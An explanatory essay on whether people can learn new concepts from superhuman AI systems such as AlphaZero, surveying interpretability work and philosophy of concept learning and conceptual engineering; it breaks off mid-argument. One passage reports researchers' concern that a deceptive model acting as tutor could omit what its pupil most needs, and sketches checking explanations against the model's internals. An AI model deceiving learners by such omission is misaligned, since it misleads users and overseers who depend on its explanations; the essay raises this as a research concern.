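# Expanding human concepts by learning from AI systems

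## What it means to lack a concept, and the proposal to learn it from a machine

A concept is a reusable way of grouping or distinguishing cases that helps a person judge, predict or act. People learn most of their concepts from other people. Since 2016, when a computer program beat one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, some researchers have proposed learning concepts from machines too. A machine that outperforms people may group cases in ways for which nobody has a concept, and these researchers propose to find those groupings inside the machine and teach them to humans. The idea comes from interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained systems arrive at their outputs. In the best-known trial, researchers taught four chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without seeing a human game. The proposal also matters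 for trust, because people increasingly have to accept or reject what AI systems tell them, and they need to understand a claim to have good reasons for rejecting it.

In chess, for example, a beginner who knows only how the pieces move might see a white rook, a black bishop and the black queen standing in that order on an open file. If a stronger player says the bishop is pinned, the beginner can see the bishop but can't tell what "pinned" refers to. They may answer "true" out of trust and be right, but they could as easily have answered "false". Neither answer would be a judgement about the position, because nothing on the board counts for them as a reason either way.

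Then the stronger player explains that a piece is pinned when it cannot leave the line of attack without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. Here the bishop can legally move, but the rook would then take the queen. After this short explanation, the newcomer can check the claim that the bishop is pinned, and can object when somebody calls a bishop pinned when it has only a pawn behind it. They can also infer that a pinned piece is a poor defender, so White may be able to take a pawn that the bishop seemed to protect.

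The newcomer could already have expressed the fact about this one position by saying "if the bishop moves, the rook takes the queen". They lacked the concept that groups this position with thousands of others that look quite different. The pin is easy to teach because its definition uses only ideas that the newcomer already has.

Other concepts take more work to learn. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk to AI researchers, Been Kim, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried to explain the Korean word *jeong* (Kim, 2023). She described it as less than love and more than liking, never romantic, and slow to grow. This description gave her listeners only a start, and she argued that they would need to learn a good deal about Korean culture before they truly understood the word.

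### Hard to check, half understood, impossible to state

Some claims are expressible, meaning that people can state and grasp them with the concepts they have, but still very hard to check. One example is the claim that chess is a draw with best play on both sides, which *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) mentions as a common belief. Anyone who knows the rules understands what would make it true. It is hard to check because chess has so many states, about 10⁴⁷ according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games. More computation or a clever proof would settle the matter, and people would understand the answer.

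*Jeong* raises a different problem, because a listener can use the word without grasping the concept. After Kim's explanation, a listener can say that there is *jeong* between two old colleagues, and may even be right, while relying on Korean speakers to determine what the word refers to. Philosophers call this deferential use. It is normal and often harmless; most people talk about enzymes or inflation this way. But people can say the same sentence whether or not they grasp the concept, so fluent talk is weak evidence of understanding.

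In the remaining situation, there is no existing word to borrow. During the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move in the second game struck commentators as very strange and changed the course of play. Players could say that the move was good, but not state the general idea behind it. According to Kim, they can perhaps explain the move in retrospect, with pages of detail, without quite seeing how to apply it to other positions. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They describe one of AlphaZero's concepts as, roughly, piece manoeuvres that span the board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies. Words express ideas that people already have, so a description of a new idea will tend to resemble an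 old one. They suggest that a truly novel concept may need a new term.

These situations often occur together. People can usually put a machine's recommendation into words ("play this move", "give this drug"), but they may not be able to do the same with the reason for it. A doctor can follow the recommendation and see whether the patient recovers. But without knowing the reason, the doctor can't tell whether the drug suits the next patient, who differs in some way that may or may not affect the system's recommendation.

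### Checking the machine, or learning from it

One response to lacking a concept is to look for indirect evidence that the machine can be trusted, without learning the concept. If a chess program keeps winning matches, a spectator who understands none of its plans still has good reason to believe its moves are strong. This works well when results are clear and come soon. It helps less with claims that can't be tested for years, or that can't be tested at all because nobody can put them into words.

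The other response is to acquire the concept, after which the claim becomes as ordinary as the one about the pinned bishop. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose using large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, as tutors. Over many turns of conversation, the model works out what the user knows and where they are confused, and it pitches its explanations at what the user can nearly do alone. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers study the model's internal workings without its help.

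They also concede the main weakness, which is that the tutor has to cooperate. A deceptive model could leave out exactly what its pupil most needs to know, so they think inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better. They sketch a hypothetical combination, in which researchers alter the model's internals while it explains itself and watch for contradictions between the two, but they report no trial of it. Learning from a machine therefore seems a poor substitute for checking it, but a person who has learned the concept can apply it before any result is in and can argue with the machine, which outside checks do not make possible.

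### The two circles

Much of this work rests on Kim's picture of the representational spaces of humans and machines as overlapping regions. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) describes the machine-learning conference keynote where she presented it, placing move 37 in the region that only machines have. She wanted a shared language that would enlarge the overlap. She expected it to be unlike any human language, and expected different tasks to need different languages.

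Schut and colleagues, including Kim, label the regions. H is human concepts and knowledge, along with the capabilities they enable, and M is the machine's equivalent. M∩H is the overlap, H−M is what only people have, and M−H is what only the machine has. Chess provides decent evidence of an overlap. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues showed that they could predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although the program had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded resemblance to people. The overlap is encouraging for teaching, which needs some common ground to start from.

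It is harder to establish whether M−H contains missing concepts, and superhuman play alone does not settle it. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of such play: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not possess. They set computing power aside and call the other two superhuman knowledge, so M−H includes both. People may be able to express a new combination of familiar ideas once somebody points it out, whereas a person who lacks a concept has no claim to consider. Some of the chess examples look closer to combinations, since Schut and colleagues say that players know the individual elements from other contexts and that the surprise lay in using them together. Drawing M and H as clearly separate circles therefore probably makes the machine's knowledge look more alien than it is.

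Kim uses the picture to criticise her own field, including her own earlier work. She argues that interpretability researchers behaved as if M equalled H and forced whatever the machine did into human terms. Her example is the saliency map, which gives each pixel of an image a number meant to show how much it mattered to the system's output. In 2018 she and her collaborators found that maps made from a trained network were virtually indistinguishable from maps made after they randomised its weights. This counts against saliency maps, but it does not quite show that the mistake was assuming M equalled H, because a method that gives the same result for a trained and a scrambled network is bad whatever concepts the network has. Kim herself partly blames the lack of a measurable goal.

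A questioner at that talk said that even if people learn some of the machine's concepts, expanding H into "H plus", the part of M still outside might contain concepts vital for safety. Kim agreed that M and H will never coincide, and thought that present human intelligence may be unable to understand some of M. People will therefore have to choose what to learn, Kim said. The questioner also asked why not restrict M instead, presumably by building machines that stay closer to human concepts. Kim did not address that alternative, and replied instead about whether people should try to learn all of M.

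She acknowledged that it is hard to know whether a machine is superhuman in a field where experts disagree, to decide which people are at the frontier, and to verify that they have learned something new. Chess removes most of these practical obstacles because games have results, ratings rank the players, and an experimenter can test a grandmaster on a position.

### AlphaZero and the Elo scale

DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017. It learns by self-play: it starts from the rules and random moves, plays against itself, and uses the results to improve. At its centre is a neural network that takes a board position and produces two outputs. The policy, p, gives a probability for each move. The value, v, estimates the outcome, on a scale where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which plays out many possible continuations from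 the current position. At every step the search favours moves that have a high policy probability, that have led to high values so far, and that it has seldom tried. How often the search visited each move yields a new set of probabilities, π, from which the program takes its move. When a game ends with result z, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

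The first term is large when the network's prediction of the result was far off, and the second is large when its policy differed from the outcome of the search. The third, weighted by c, keeps the parameters small. The adjusted network then guides the next games, and the cycle repeats.

In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) describe training their system on chess for about nine hours and then playing it in 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, whose evaluation rules human experts had designed. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. It examined about 60 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so raw speed cannot explain the result, which makes the network a plausible place to look for concepts. But the team also estimates that AlphaZero considers tens of thousands of moves per decision and a grandmaster only hundreds, so some of its lead over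 humans must come from calculation that no lesson could teach.

An Elo rating measures playing strength relative to other players. The difference between two ratings predicts the stronger player's expected score per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. In the tables of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), a 100-point lead corresponds to a score of 0.64 and a 200-point lead to 0.76. After each game, a player's rating changes by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a factor that is 10 for top players. A grandmaster therefore gains 3.6 points for beating someone rated 100 points lower and loses 1.4 for a draw. Frequent draws keep rating gaps small at the top. AlphaZero's match against Stockfish was lopsided, but its score was 0.57, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 50 points. To find advanced ideas, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023)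 compared two versions of AlphaZero rated 75 points apart. Their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives an expected score of 0.68 for that gap, but FIDE's table gives 0.60, so the stronger version's edge was real but smaller than the preprint suggests.

### Degrees of having a concept

A player's rating can rise because they memorised openings or slept better, so a higher rating does not prove that they have learned a particular concept. Testing for that requires tasks in which success depends on the concept, and some of these tasks demand more of the player than others.

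At the lowest level, the newcomer only repeats the word "pinned" when the coach says it. At the next level, they recognise cases, such as pins in diagrams much like those in the lesson. At the third, they use the concept in new cases. In an unfamiliar position with different pieces, and without a hint, they take a pawn because its defender is pinned. At the highest level, they can explain the concept and spot its misuse. They can say why a knight never pins anything, and can correct a friend who says "pin" when the more valuable piece stands in front, which is a skewer.

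Concept acquisition begins at the third rung, when a person can correctly apply the concept to cases they couldn't solve by remembering the examples. Schut and colleagues set a similar standard. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, where "knowledge" means that it helps with some task and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant, and they test for it on unseen positions. In their example, a person who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to identify beaks in birds.

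People do not always reach the rungs in order. A strong player may repeatedly find the right move without being able to say what the positions have in common, and a commentator may explain pins well but overlook one in their own game. Long practice does not guarantee reaching the top rung either. Another member of Kim's audience brought up the p-value, a statistical measure of how surprising a set of data would be if there were no real effect. People who work with it all the time still mistake it for confirmation of their hypothesis.

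The difference between the upper two rungs matters most for judging a machine. If a teacher marks a learner's answers on new cases by comparing them with the machine's, high marks show that the learner has picked up the machine's way of sorting cases, including any mistakes in it. To catch such a mistake, the learner must be able to say when the concept does not apply, and must have some ground for saying so other than the machine's answer.

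## Philosophical arguments on whether a mind can learn wholly new concepts

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can learn a concept that, unlike the pin in chess, cannot be defined in terms the learner already understands. Their arguments bear on whether people could come to understand claims that no human can now express. Some imply that this would take years of work or be impossible. Donald Davidson's argument suggests that something humans could never express would not be a claim at all.

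### Fodor's case against learning basic concepts

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor based his account of learning on a standard psychology experiment. A participant sees shapes of different sizes and colours, hears which of them count as a "dax", and has to work out the rule. They may guess that daxes are round, give that up when a red square turns out to be a dax, and settle on "small or red". They use the evidence to work out which rule is right, but they must already have the concepts *small*, *red* and *or* to guess it.

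Fodor thought that all concept learning would have to work this way, if it happened at all. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, follow the argument through three versions, of which the earliest runs roughly like this:

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about what it means and test it against evidence.
2. A person can form a hypothesis only out of concepts they already have.
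3. A basic concept is not built from other concepts, so a hypothesis that states its meaning has to use that same concept.
4. Therefore nobody can learn a basic concept.

To learn the concept *red*, someone who lacks it would have to guess that it applies to red things, and they can't make this guess without already having the concept.

In 1981 Fodor added that most everyday words express basic concepts, since every attempt to define them in simpler terms had failed. It follows that people have learned hardly any of their concepts. His notorious example of an unlearned concept was *carburetor*. He said at the time that he was not convinced himself.

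Fodor later dropped the point about definitions and drew a stronger conclusion, that people can't learn even definable concepts. He explained why in a symposium talk transcribed in Niyogi and Snedeker's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005). *Bachelor* has a definition, but to test whether bachelors are unmarried men, a person must think about the property of being an unmarried man, and Fodor held that anyone who can think about a property already has the concept of it. Psychologists usually test for a concept by asking people to sort cases, and Fodor thought this was backwards, because people sort things by thinking about them. His view requires so little for having a concept that a chess beginner who can follow the definition of a pin would count as already having the concept, even if they could not find a pin on any board.

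Fodor thought a concept could be unlearned without being inborn. In 2008 he suggested that people learn a stereotype from examples, and that the brain then locks onto the property behind it without any reasoning.

Suppose there is a true claim that nobody can express today. If its concepts are combinations of basic ones that people have, a teacher can spell them out, and Fodor's earlier argument is no obstacle. If they aren't, no explanation will let a person reason their way to them. Well-chosen examples might still cause the person to acquire the right concepts, but they would have no grounds for thinking that those concepts picked out the right properties.

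### Luck, memory and chunks

Many critics attack the first premise. In *Learning Matters* (2011), Margolis and Laurence argue that people also learn by memorising, by association and from what others tell them, and that some of these routes can lead to new concepts. Deigan, in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023), accepts hypothesis testing but denies that it is circular. Many models of the mind generate hypotheses at random, so a learner can stumble on one that they had no reliable ability to think of before, just as someone can hit a bullseye by luck without having the ability to hit one. Once the learner labels the hypothesis, they can return to it at will.

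Rule and Piantadosi offer a more general reply, arguing that a human mind with unlimited time and memory could carry out any computation. If concepts are computations, such a mind could express any concept, and Fodor was wrong to suppose that learning a concept must add to the mind's ultimate powers. Real minds have tight limits, so learning can make new thoughts possible for them. For example, someone who can combine at most five symbols at once cannot express a concept that takes six. But if they first form two chunks of three symbols each and name the chunks, they can express the concept with two symbols.

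On this view, if nobody can express a claim today, it is only because nobody has learned the right chunks yet. This is encouraging if minds really are computations, but it sets no limit on how many chunks a person would need to learn first, and the chain could easily take more than a lifetime to learn.

### Carey on how children learn to count

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, rejects Fodor's assumptions about learning, citing evidence of how animals and children acquire new representations. Young indigo buntings, for example, learn where north is by watching which point the night sky turns around. Buntings raised in a planetarium whose sky turned around a different point later steered by that point. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), Carey argues that these birds neither choose among hypotheses nor build the new representation out of old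 ones. Rule and Piantadosi answer that the birds may only be tuning a representation they were born with.

Her main example is counting. Before they learn number words, babies can track up to three objects and roughly compare the sizes of larger collections. They soon learn the difference between "a dog" and "dogs" from language. None of this lets them think of exactly seven things, because seven is too many to track individually and their sense of larger quantities is only approximate.

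Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children can recite "one, two, three, four" and point to one object per word, but the list means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They then learn what "one" means, and take all the other number words to mean something like "some". Seven to nine months later they learn "two", and after that "three" and "four". A child who has learned only "one" and "two" fails to give five toys when asked for them.

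By now the child has a memorised list of number words and a separate grasp of a few small quantities. When they count three toys, they may notice that the last word they say is also their word for that many toys. According to Carey, this leads them to match the order of the words to the order of the quantities, which increase by one each time. From these few cases, they conclude that every word in the list means one more than the word before it. This happens a year and a half to two years after they first learned to recite the list, and from then on they understand "seven" to mean exactly seven.

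Carey calls the process of learning wholly new concepts bootstrapping. The learner starts with placeholders, symbols that mean little beyond their relations to one another, and gradually gives them meaning by matching them to things the learner already understands.

The philosopher Georges Rey objects that Carey's account assumes what it is meant to explain. According to Clatterbuck and Gentry's *Learning incommensurate concepts*, his argument is that a child who sees that the list and the quantities share a structure must already be able to represent that structure, so there is nothing left to learn. Rey adds that Carey describes only how a child becomes able to use concepts it already possessed. Carey replies that "possessed" here means only that the child could come to have those concepts, which nobody denies.

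Piantadosi and others offered a rival account of the same facts in 2012. Their computer model started with concepts for sets of one to four things, the order of the count list and a powerful logic. It worked through more than 11,000 combinations of these and arrived at the rule for counting to ten, passing through stages much like a child's. If children do the same, "seven" is a new combination of old parts. Carey doubts that toddlers have the logic, but she concedes that if infants have enough of it to express arithmetic, she would have to withdraw her claim that bootstrapping gives them new expressive power.

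She also points to Alex, a grey parrot whom Irene Pepperberg trained for over 30 years. Alex could say the number of objects in sets of one to six. Pepperberg then taught him to name the numerals 7 and 8, and that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 bigger than 7, but never paired either numeral with a set of objects. The first time someone asked him about seven objects, he answered "seven". For eight, he said "seven" and immediately corrected himself. His training was consistent with 7 meaning any number above six, and nobody had told him whether his answers were right. His success is evidence against the 2012 model, since he never learned a count list. It is weaker evidence against Rey, because a parrot who can tell seven objects from eight must already represent those quantities in some way, and may only have learned words for them.

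Philosophers have recently tried to explain more exactly how placeholders get their meaning. A pupil can calculate with the formula *f = ma* before they properly understand what mass is. Jacob Beck argues that such rules of use guide a learner towards the new concept without containing it. De Benedetto and Poth (2024), in *Bootstrapping Concepts via Hybridization*, find this promising but incomplete, because Beck does not describe the mental process that leads from rules to meaning. They propose that learners repeatedly blend representations from different domains. Clatterbuck and Gentry draw on machine learning, where some algorithms change the features a system uses to compare cases, so that new groups of similar cases emerge. These algorithms show that a learning process need not start with the concept it ends with, although children may not learn in this way.

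If nobody can express a claim today, it matters little whether the capacity to express it was already in the mind. A child of two and a half can't judge whether a box holds seven toys, but can by about four. Carey's account suggests how adults might make a similar advance, by learning new symbols as a system and gradually connecting them to familiar cases. Scientists have made such advances without a teacher. *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) recounts how Kepler coined the term *vis motrix* for whatever the Sun emits that moves the planets, then spent years giving it content through analogies with light and magnetism. Years of schooling do not guarantee such an advance, however. Carey also reports that half of the American students who take the SAT, a college entrance exam, do not understand fractions and decimals.

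### Facts that human minds could never grasp

Thomas Nagel argued in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974) that some facts may lie beyond human concepts. He pointed out that infinite numbers would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before the mathematician Georg Cantor discovered them. If facts do not depend on anyone knowing them, there is no guarantee that human minds can form all the concepts needed to understand them. His candidate for such a fact was what a bat's experience is like for the bat. Nagel's argument makes such facts seem likely, but he could not use it to state one.

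Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) defines a mind as cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. For example, a mind that could form ideas only by copying what it perceives could never think of atoms. It could therefore never explain the visible things that atoms explain, although it might well notice that they needed explaining. McGinn believes that humans are in this position about consciousness. He thinks some natural property connects experience to the brain, but human minds cannot conceive of it. Introspection acquaints people with experience but not with its basis in the brain, and observing the brain reveals only more physical properties.

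Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing two senses of "understand". People may be able to state a theory correctly without grasping it intuitively. Physicists, for example, can write down and test the equations of quantum mechanics without being able to picture what they describe. In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), Daniel Dennett objects to the comparison with animals. A monkey can understand neither questions about electrons nor their answers, whereas people can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness.

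Dennett's point is less reassuring about claims that nobody can express, because people may lack the question as well as the answer. If McGinn is right about any of these claims, teaching will never help. Hofweber observes that a person must be able to represent something to know it, so nobody could ever know such a claim either. Vlerick and Boudry leave open a better outcome, in which people can write the claim down and test it even though it never feels intelligible.

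### Davidson against untranslatable schemes

The American philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that talk of wholly alien concepts makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), he takes a conceptual scheme to be what languages share when speakers can translate between them. A scheme completely different from ours would then belong to a language that is largely true but that we could not translate. Davidson argues that we have no clear idea of what "true" would mean here. An English speaker says when a German sentence is true by translating it, as in "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." Davidson follows the logician Alfred Tarski, who required any adequate theory of truth for a language to yield a statement of this form for every sentence in it. Davidson concludes that we cannot understand what truth means in another language without translation.

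He treats partial failures of translation differently. If a companion watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", they may have misjudged where its smaller mast stands, or they may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. We can interpret other people only by assuming that they mostly believe what we take to be true. When a disagreement remains, we don't have to attribute it to different concepts rather than different opinions.

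If Davidson is right, the idea of a claim that no human could ever express is confused, because we would have no reason to call something a claim if every attempt to translate it failed. But it matters whether we must translate it into the language we speak now or one we could learn. An adult's "there are seven" has no translation into the words of a child who understands only "one" and "two". Hernández Iglesias similarly argues in *Esquemas y rudimentos* that Davidson's principle conflicts with any explanation of how people learn languages and how languages develop.

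Nagel answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined a species whose members all have a permanent mental age of nine. They can talk, but they can't understand general relativity. If one of them suspected there were truths none of them could grasp, it would be right, even if no cleverer creatures existed. Yet Davidson's reasoning would count the suspicion as nonsense. This leaves Davidson with a narrower point about evidence, that anyone who says an uninterpretable string of signs expresses a profound truth needs some reason to think it expresses anything.

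### Kuhn on learning a language instead of translating it

Davidson complained that Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, described the concepts of past scientists perfectly well in modern English while claiming they were incommensurable with modern ones. In the late 1960s and 1970s, according to *Kuhn on Translation* (2024), Kuhn compared scientists on either side of a revolution to members of two language communities who must become translators. This comparison left him open to Davidson's complaint.

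In 1983 Kuhn replied by distinguishing translation from interpretation (discussed in Melogno 2020). A historian who reads eighteenth-century chemistry has to learn what "phlogiston" meant much as a child learns a first language, from its use alongside related words. Afterwards the historian can think in either vocabulary and explain the old one to modern readers, but no modern word can replace "phlogiston", because modern chemistry groups substances differently. Translation fails only locally, since most other words carry over without trouble.

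According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn later held that scientists could make and understand certain statements only after they had introduced a particular theory. A claim that nobody can express today might therefore become expressible, but people would have to learn a group of connected terms together before they could assess the claim.

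Carey describes a small-scale case from schools, where many children have a single concept of heaviness that covers both weight and density. They believe that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing, and they cannot state a rule for which objects float because their concept doesn't separate weight from density. In a course that Carol Smith designed, pupils who say that a grain of rice weighs nothing have to explain why 50 grains weigh something. They also study boxes with dots inside, where the total number of dots stands for weight and the number per box for density. Once they can tell weight and density apart, they can work out what decides whether an object floats. However, a large proportion of secondary school students never make this change.

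### Eklund on alien languages

New terms in scientific theories are mostly familiar sorts of nouns, verbs and adjectives. Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala University, asks whether a language could have none of these. He imagines an explorer who finds such a language and teaches its speakers ours. In his story, they learn when to use our sentences but find it incredible that reality could contain objects, properties and relations, as it must for those sentences to be true.

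In *Three Kinds of Alienness* (2024), Eklund calls one language alien relative to another if added elements give it a different structure. Suppose a language had only names and simple descriptions, as in "Rex barks". Its speakers could not say that every dog barks, however many names and descriptions they added. They would need "every", a different kind of word that combines with others in a different way. Eklund thinks that some possible languages are alien in this sense to every human language. He argues, in a passage from his book quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Alien Structure*, that it would be a miracle if all possible languages were among the ones familiar to us.

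This is a good reason not to assume that human languages exhaust the possibilities. It is a much weaker reason to believe that the world has features only an alien language could describe, and Eklund treats it as a further question whether alien resources could successfully describe a familiar kind of world. Two languages might also describe the same facts in forms that require very different mental abilities to understand. If some claims do need an alien language, people would have to learn a new way of putting thoughts together, not just new vocabulary. Like the explorer's pupils, they might learn only to use the sentences at the right moments, without seeing how those sentences could be true.

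Eklund has since applied the idea to machines in *AI and Alien Languages*, which treats AI systems as language users that may be very different from people. Chatbots learn from human writing, so they have presumably absorbed human grammar. An alien structure seems more likely in a system's internal workings, where alignment researchers worry about ontology mismatch, in which a machine's model of the world has no parts that correspond to familiar human concepts.

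## Conceptual engineering: designing and adopting new concepts on purpose

If no part of a machine's model of the world matches human concepts, people might be able to make new concepts that match the model. Scientists have long made and revised concepts on purpose, and philosophers now study this practice, which they call conceptual engineering. They have worked out standards for judging new concepts, but they disagree about whether anyone can make a word mean what they want it to.

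### Carnap on replacing "fish"

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the classic account of conceptual engineering in 1950 and called his method explication. His chapter on the method, published in Czech as *O explikaci* (Carnap, 1968), describes two steps. The first is to make an inexact concept clear enough to work with, usually by giving examples. Someone explicating "salt", for instance, should say whether they mean table salt or the much wider class that chemists call salts. The second step is to set exact rules for a new concept to replace the old one, such as "sodium chloride".

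Carnap's best-known example is "fish". The everyday word once meant roughly any animal that lives in water, so people who called whales fish were using it correctly. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap labels *piscis*. It covers cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and breathe through gills, so it excludes whales and seals. Carnap holds that zoologists changed the rules of the language, with good reason given the facts about animals, but did not refute the old belief that whales are fish. They could have chosen an equally exact concept that included whales.

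Carnap set four criteria for a replacement concept. It should be similar enough to the old concept to serve in most of the same uses, though he tolerated large differences. The rules for its use should be exact. It should be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general laws or theorems. It should also be simple, but this matters least, mainly for choosing between candidates that are otherwise about equally good. *Piscis* is not very similar to "fish", but it is far more fruitful, because cold-blooded vertebrates with gills share enough for zoologists to generalise about them, whereas animals that live in water have little else in common. Brun (2015) points out in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that all four criteria are matters of degree, so several replacements may be adequate and none is the single correct one.

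Astronomers made a similar choice in 2006, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* treats as a model case. After they found several objects much like the known planets, the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet must orbit the Sun, be heavy enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition, so it lost its status as a planet, while the other eight kept theirs.

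Explication can also reveal that one word has two meanings. Scientists often say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap separated two things they might mean. One is that the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence is above a chosen threshold. The other is that the evidence makes the hypothesis more probable than it would be without the evidence.

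Suppose someone draws a card from an ordinary pack and reveals only that it is black. The probability that it is the ace of spades rises from 1/52 to 1/26, so the evidence confirms this hypothesis in the second sense, though the hypothesis remains unlikely. The probability that it is some other card falls from 51/52 to 25/26. If the threshold is 0.9, the evidence confirms that hypothesis in the first sense but not in the second.

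The philosopher Carl Hempel showed that several harmless-looking assumptions about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap avoided this result by distinguishing two senses of "confirmation" and showing that some of the assumptions concern one sense and some the other. He had sometimes confused the two in the first edition of his book, so even an expert on a concept can miss a distinction within it.

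By Carnap's criteria, people could have good reason to adopt a machine's concept that resembles nothing they already use, if it is fruitful. Exactness would be harder to achieve, because if people know the concept only from examples, somebody still has to write rules for applying it.

### New concepts and repaired ones

Carnap's method starts from a concept that people already have. David Chalmers argues that this is only half of the subject, since engineers build new bridges as well as repairing old ones. His *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* (2020) distinguishes "de novo" engineering, which makes a new concept, from re-engineering, which fixes or replaces an old one. One of his examples of a new concept is supervenience. A picture's beauty supervenes on its dots of colour if anyone who copied all the dots would thereby copy the beauty. Philosophers already had a working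 concept of identity, but it didn't let them state this weaker relation.

Chalmers divides conceptual engineering into designing a concept, evaluating it and getting people to use it. A designer can specify a concept with a definition, rules of inference or a set of clear cases. When the concept comes from an AI system, people have to find out what it is before they can specify it, and at first they may have only clear cases.

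Evaluating a concept means checking whether it serves its purpose. Language models can help with this even when people devised the concept. In *Conceptual Engineering Using Large Language Models* (2023), Bradley Allen prompted a model to apply proposed definitions, including the astronomers' definition of a planet, to entries from the Wikidata database. Such a test can expose cases that a definition handles badly, but it doesn't give people a new concept.

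The designer must also choose between reusing an old word and coining a new one. Old words have established roles, which is why, as Chalmers notes, extending "marriage" to same-sex couples achieved more than inventing "civil union". New words are harder to spread but cause less confusion. A machine's concept has no established role in human life, so a new word seems the better choice. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed in 2025 to train such words into language models.

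Chalmers also thinks concepts matter mainly because of the claims people can make with them. Philosophers care about supervenience, for example, because they want to know whether the mental supervenes on the physical. If he is right, before learning a machine's concept, people should ask which claims it would let them understand and whether any of those claims matter to them.

*Gender and Race* (Haslanger, 2000) distinguishes three ways to approach a question such as "What is knowledge?" We can ask what our concept is, what kind of thing in the world our word picks out, or why we need such a concept and which one would serve that purpose best. Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, takes the third approach to gender. She wants a concept that helps fight injustice, so she defines women by the subordinate social position that societies attach to real or supposed female bodies, rather than by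 anatomy. She explicitly presents this definition as a useful revision, not a report of what people mean.

Haslanger argues that stating truths can't be the only purpose of concepts, because truths are too easy to come by. She could list any number of them about the room she is in without producing a theory. Anyone who searches a neural network for concepts faces the same problem, because a network can group cases in countless ways, most of which would be useless to a person. A grouping might also be useful to a machine but not to a human. For example, a pattern that helps only when a player calculates as much as AlphaZero does would be of little use to a human player.

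### Does a new concept change the subject?

In 1963, the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication does not solve philosophical problems. People who ask what truth or knowledge is are puzzled about the concepts they use every day, so offering them an exact scientific concept instead changes the subject. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart.

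Carnap replied that many philosophical problems exist only because everyday language is vague, and that nothing of value is lost if a problem disappears when someone states it precisely. His treatment of confirmation supports him, since Hempel's paradox came from confusing two concepts. But his reply doesn't fully answer Strawson's second point, that to show a new concept helps with an old problem, someone has to explain how the new concept relates to the old one, which requires understanding the old one well.

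Haslanger says that a theorist may keep the old word if its central functions stay the same, for instance if it still helps explain the main things people used it to describe. By this standard, astronomers could reasonably keep the word "planet" when they redefined it in 2006. In *How Not to Change the Subject* (Haslanger, 2020), she admits that it is somewhat unclear why such a change should count as an improvement rather than a replacement, but argues that the role some social concepts play can justify calling it an improvement. Chalmers, defending new words, replies more simply that the engineer often *is* changing the subject, because the new subject is interesting too.

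This reply works well when a machine's concept has its own name, because nobody will mistake it for an answer to an older question. Strawson's objection is more serious when a new concept keeps an old word. Suppose a patient asks whether a treatment is safe, and a medical system answers "yes" because its designers counted a treatment as safe if few patients returned to hospital within a month. The answer may be true in the designers' sense without telling the patient what they wanted to know.

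### Who controls what a word means

The philosopher Herman Cappelen is one of the best-known advocates of conceptual engineering and also one of the most pessimistic. In *Conceptual Engineering* (2018), he argues that any word could have had many slightly different meanings. For example, philosophers have proposed hundreds of definitions of "knows" that differ only over odd cases. Words acquired their meanings through a messy, unplanned process, so it would be surprising if each had ended up with the best one available. Cappelen concludes that people should try to improve those meanings.

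Yet Cappelen also believes that people have almost no control over meanings. He is an externalist, which means that he thinks the meaning of a word depends partly on things outside its users' minds, such as the word's history, the opinions of experts and the nature of the things around them. On one influential view, "gold" refers to whatever substance people were naming when they introduced the word. If every speaker today decided that "gold" should cover some other yellow metal as well, that decision alone would not change what the word refers to. Koch (2018), in *The Externalist Challenge to Conceptual Engineering*, sets out the resulting objection as an argument:

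1. Externalism is true of many words, including those that conceptual engineers want to change.
2. If externalism is true of a word, people cannot control its meaning.
3. If people cannot control a word's meaning, conceptual engineering does not work for it.
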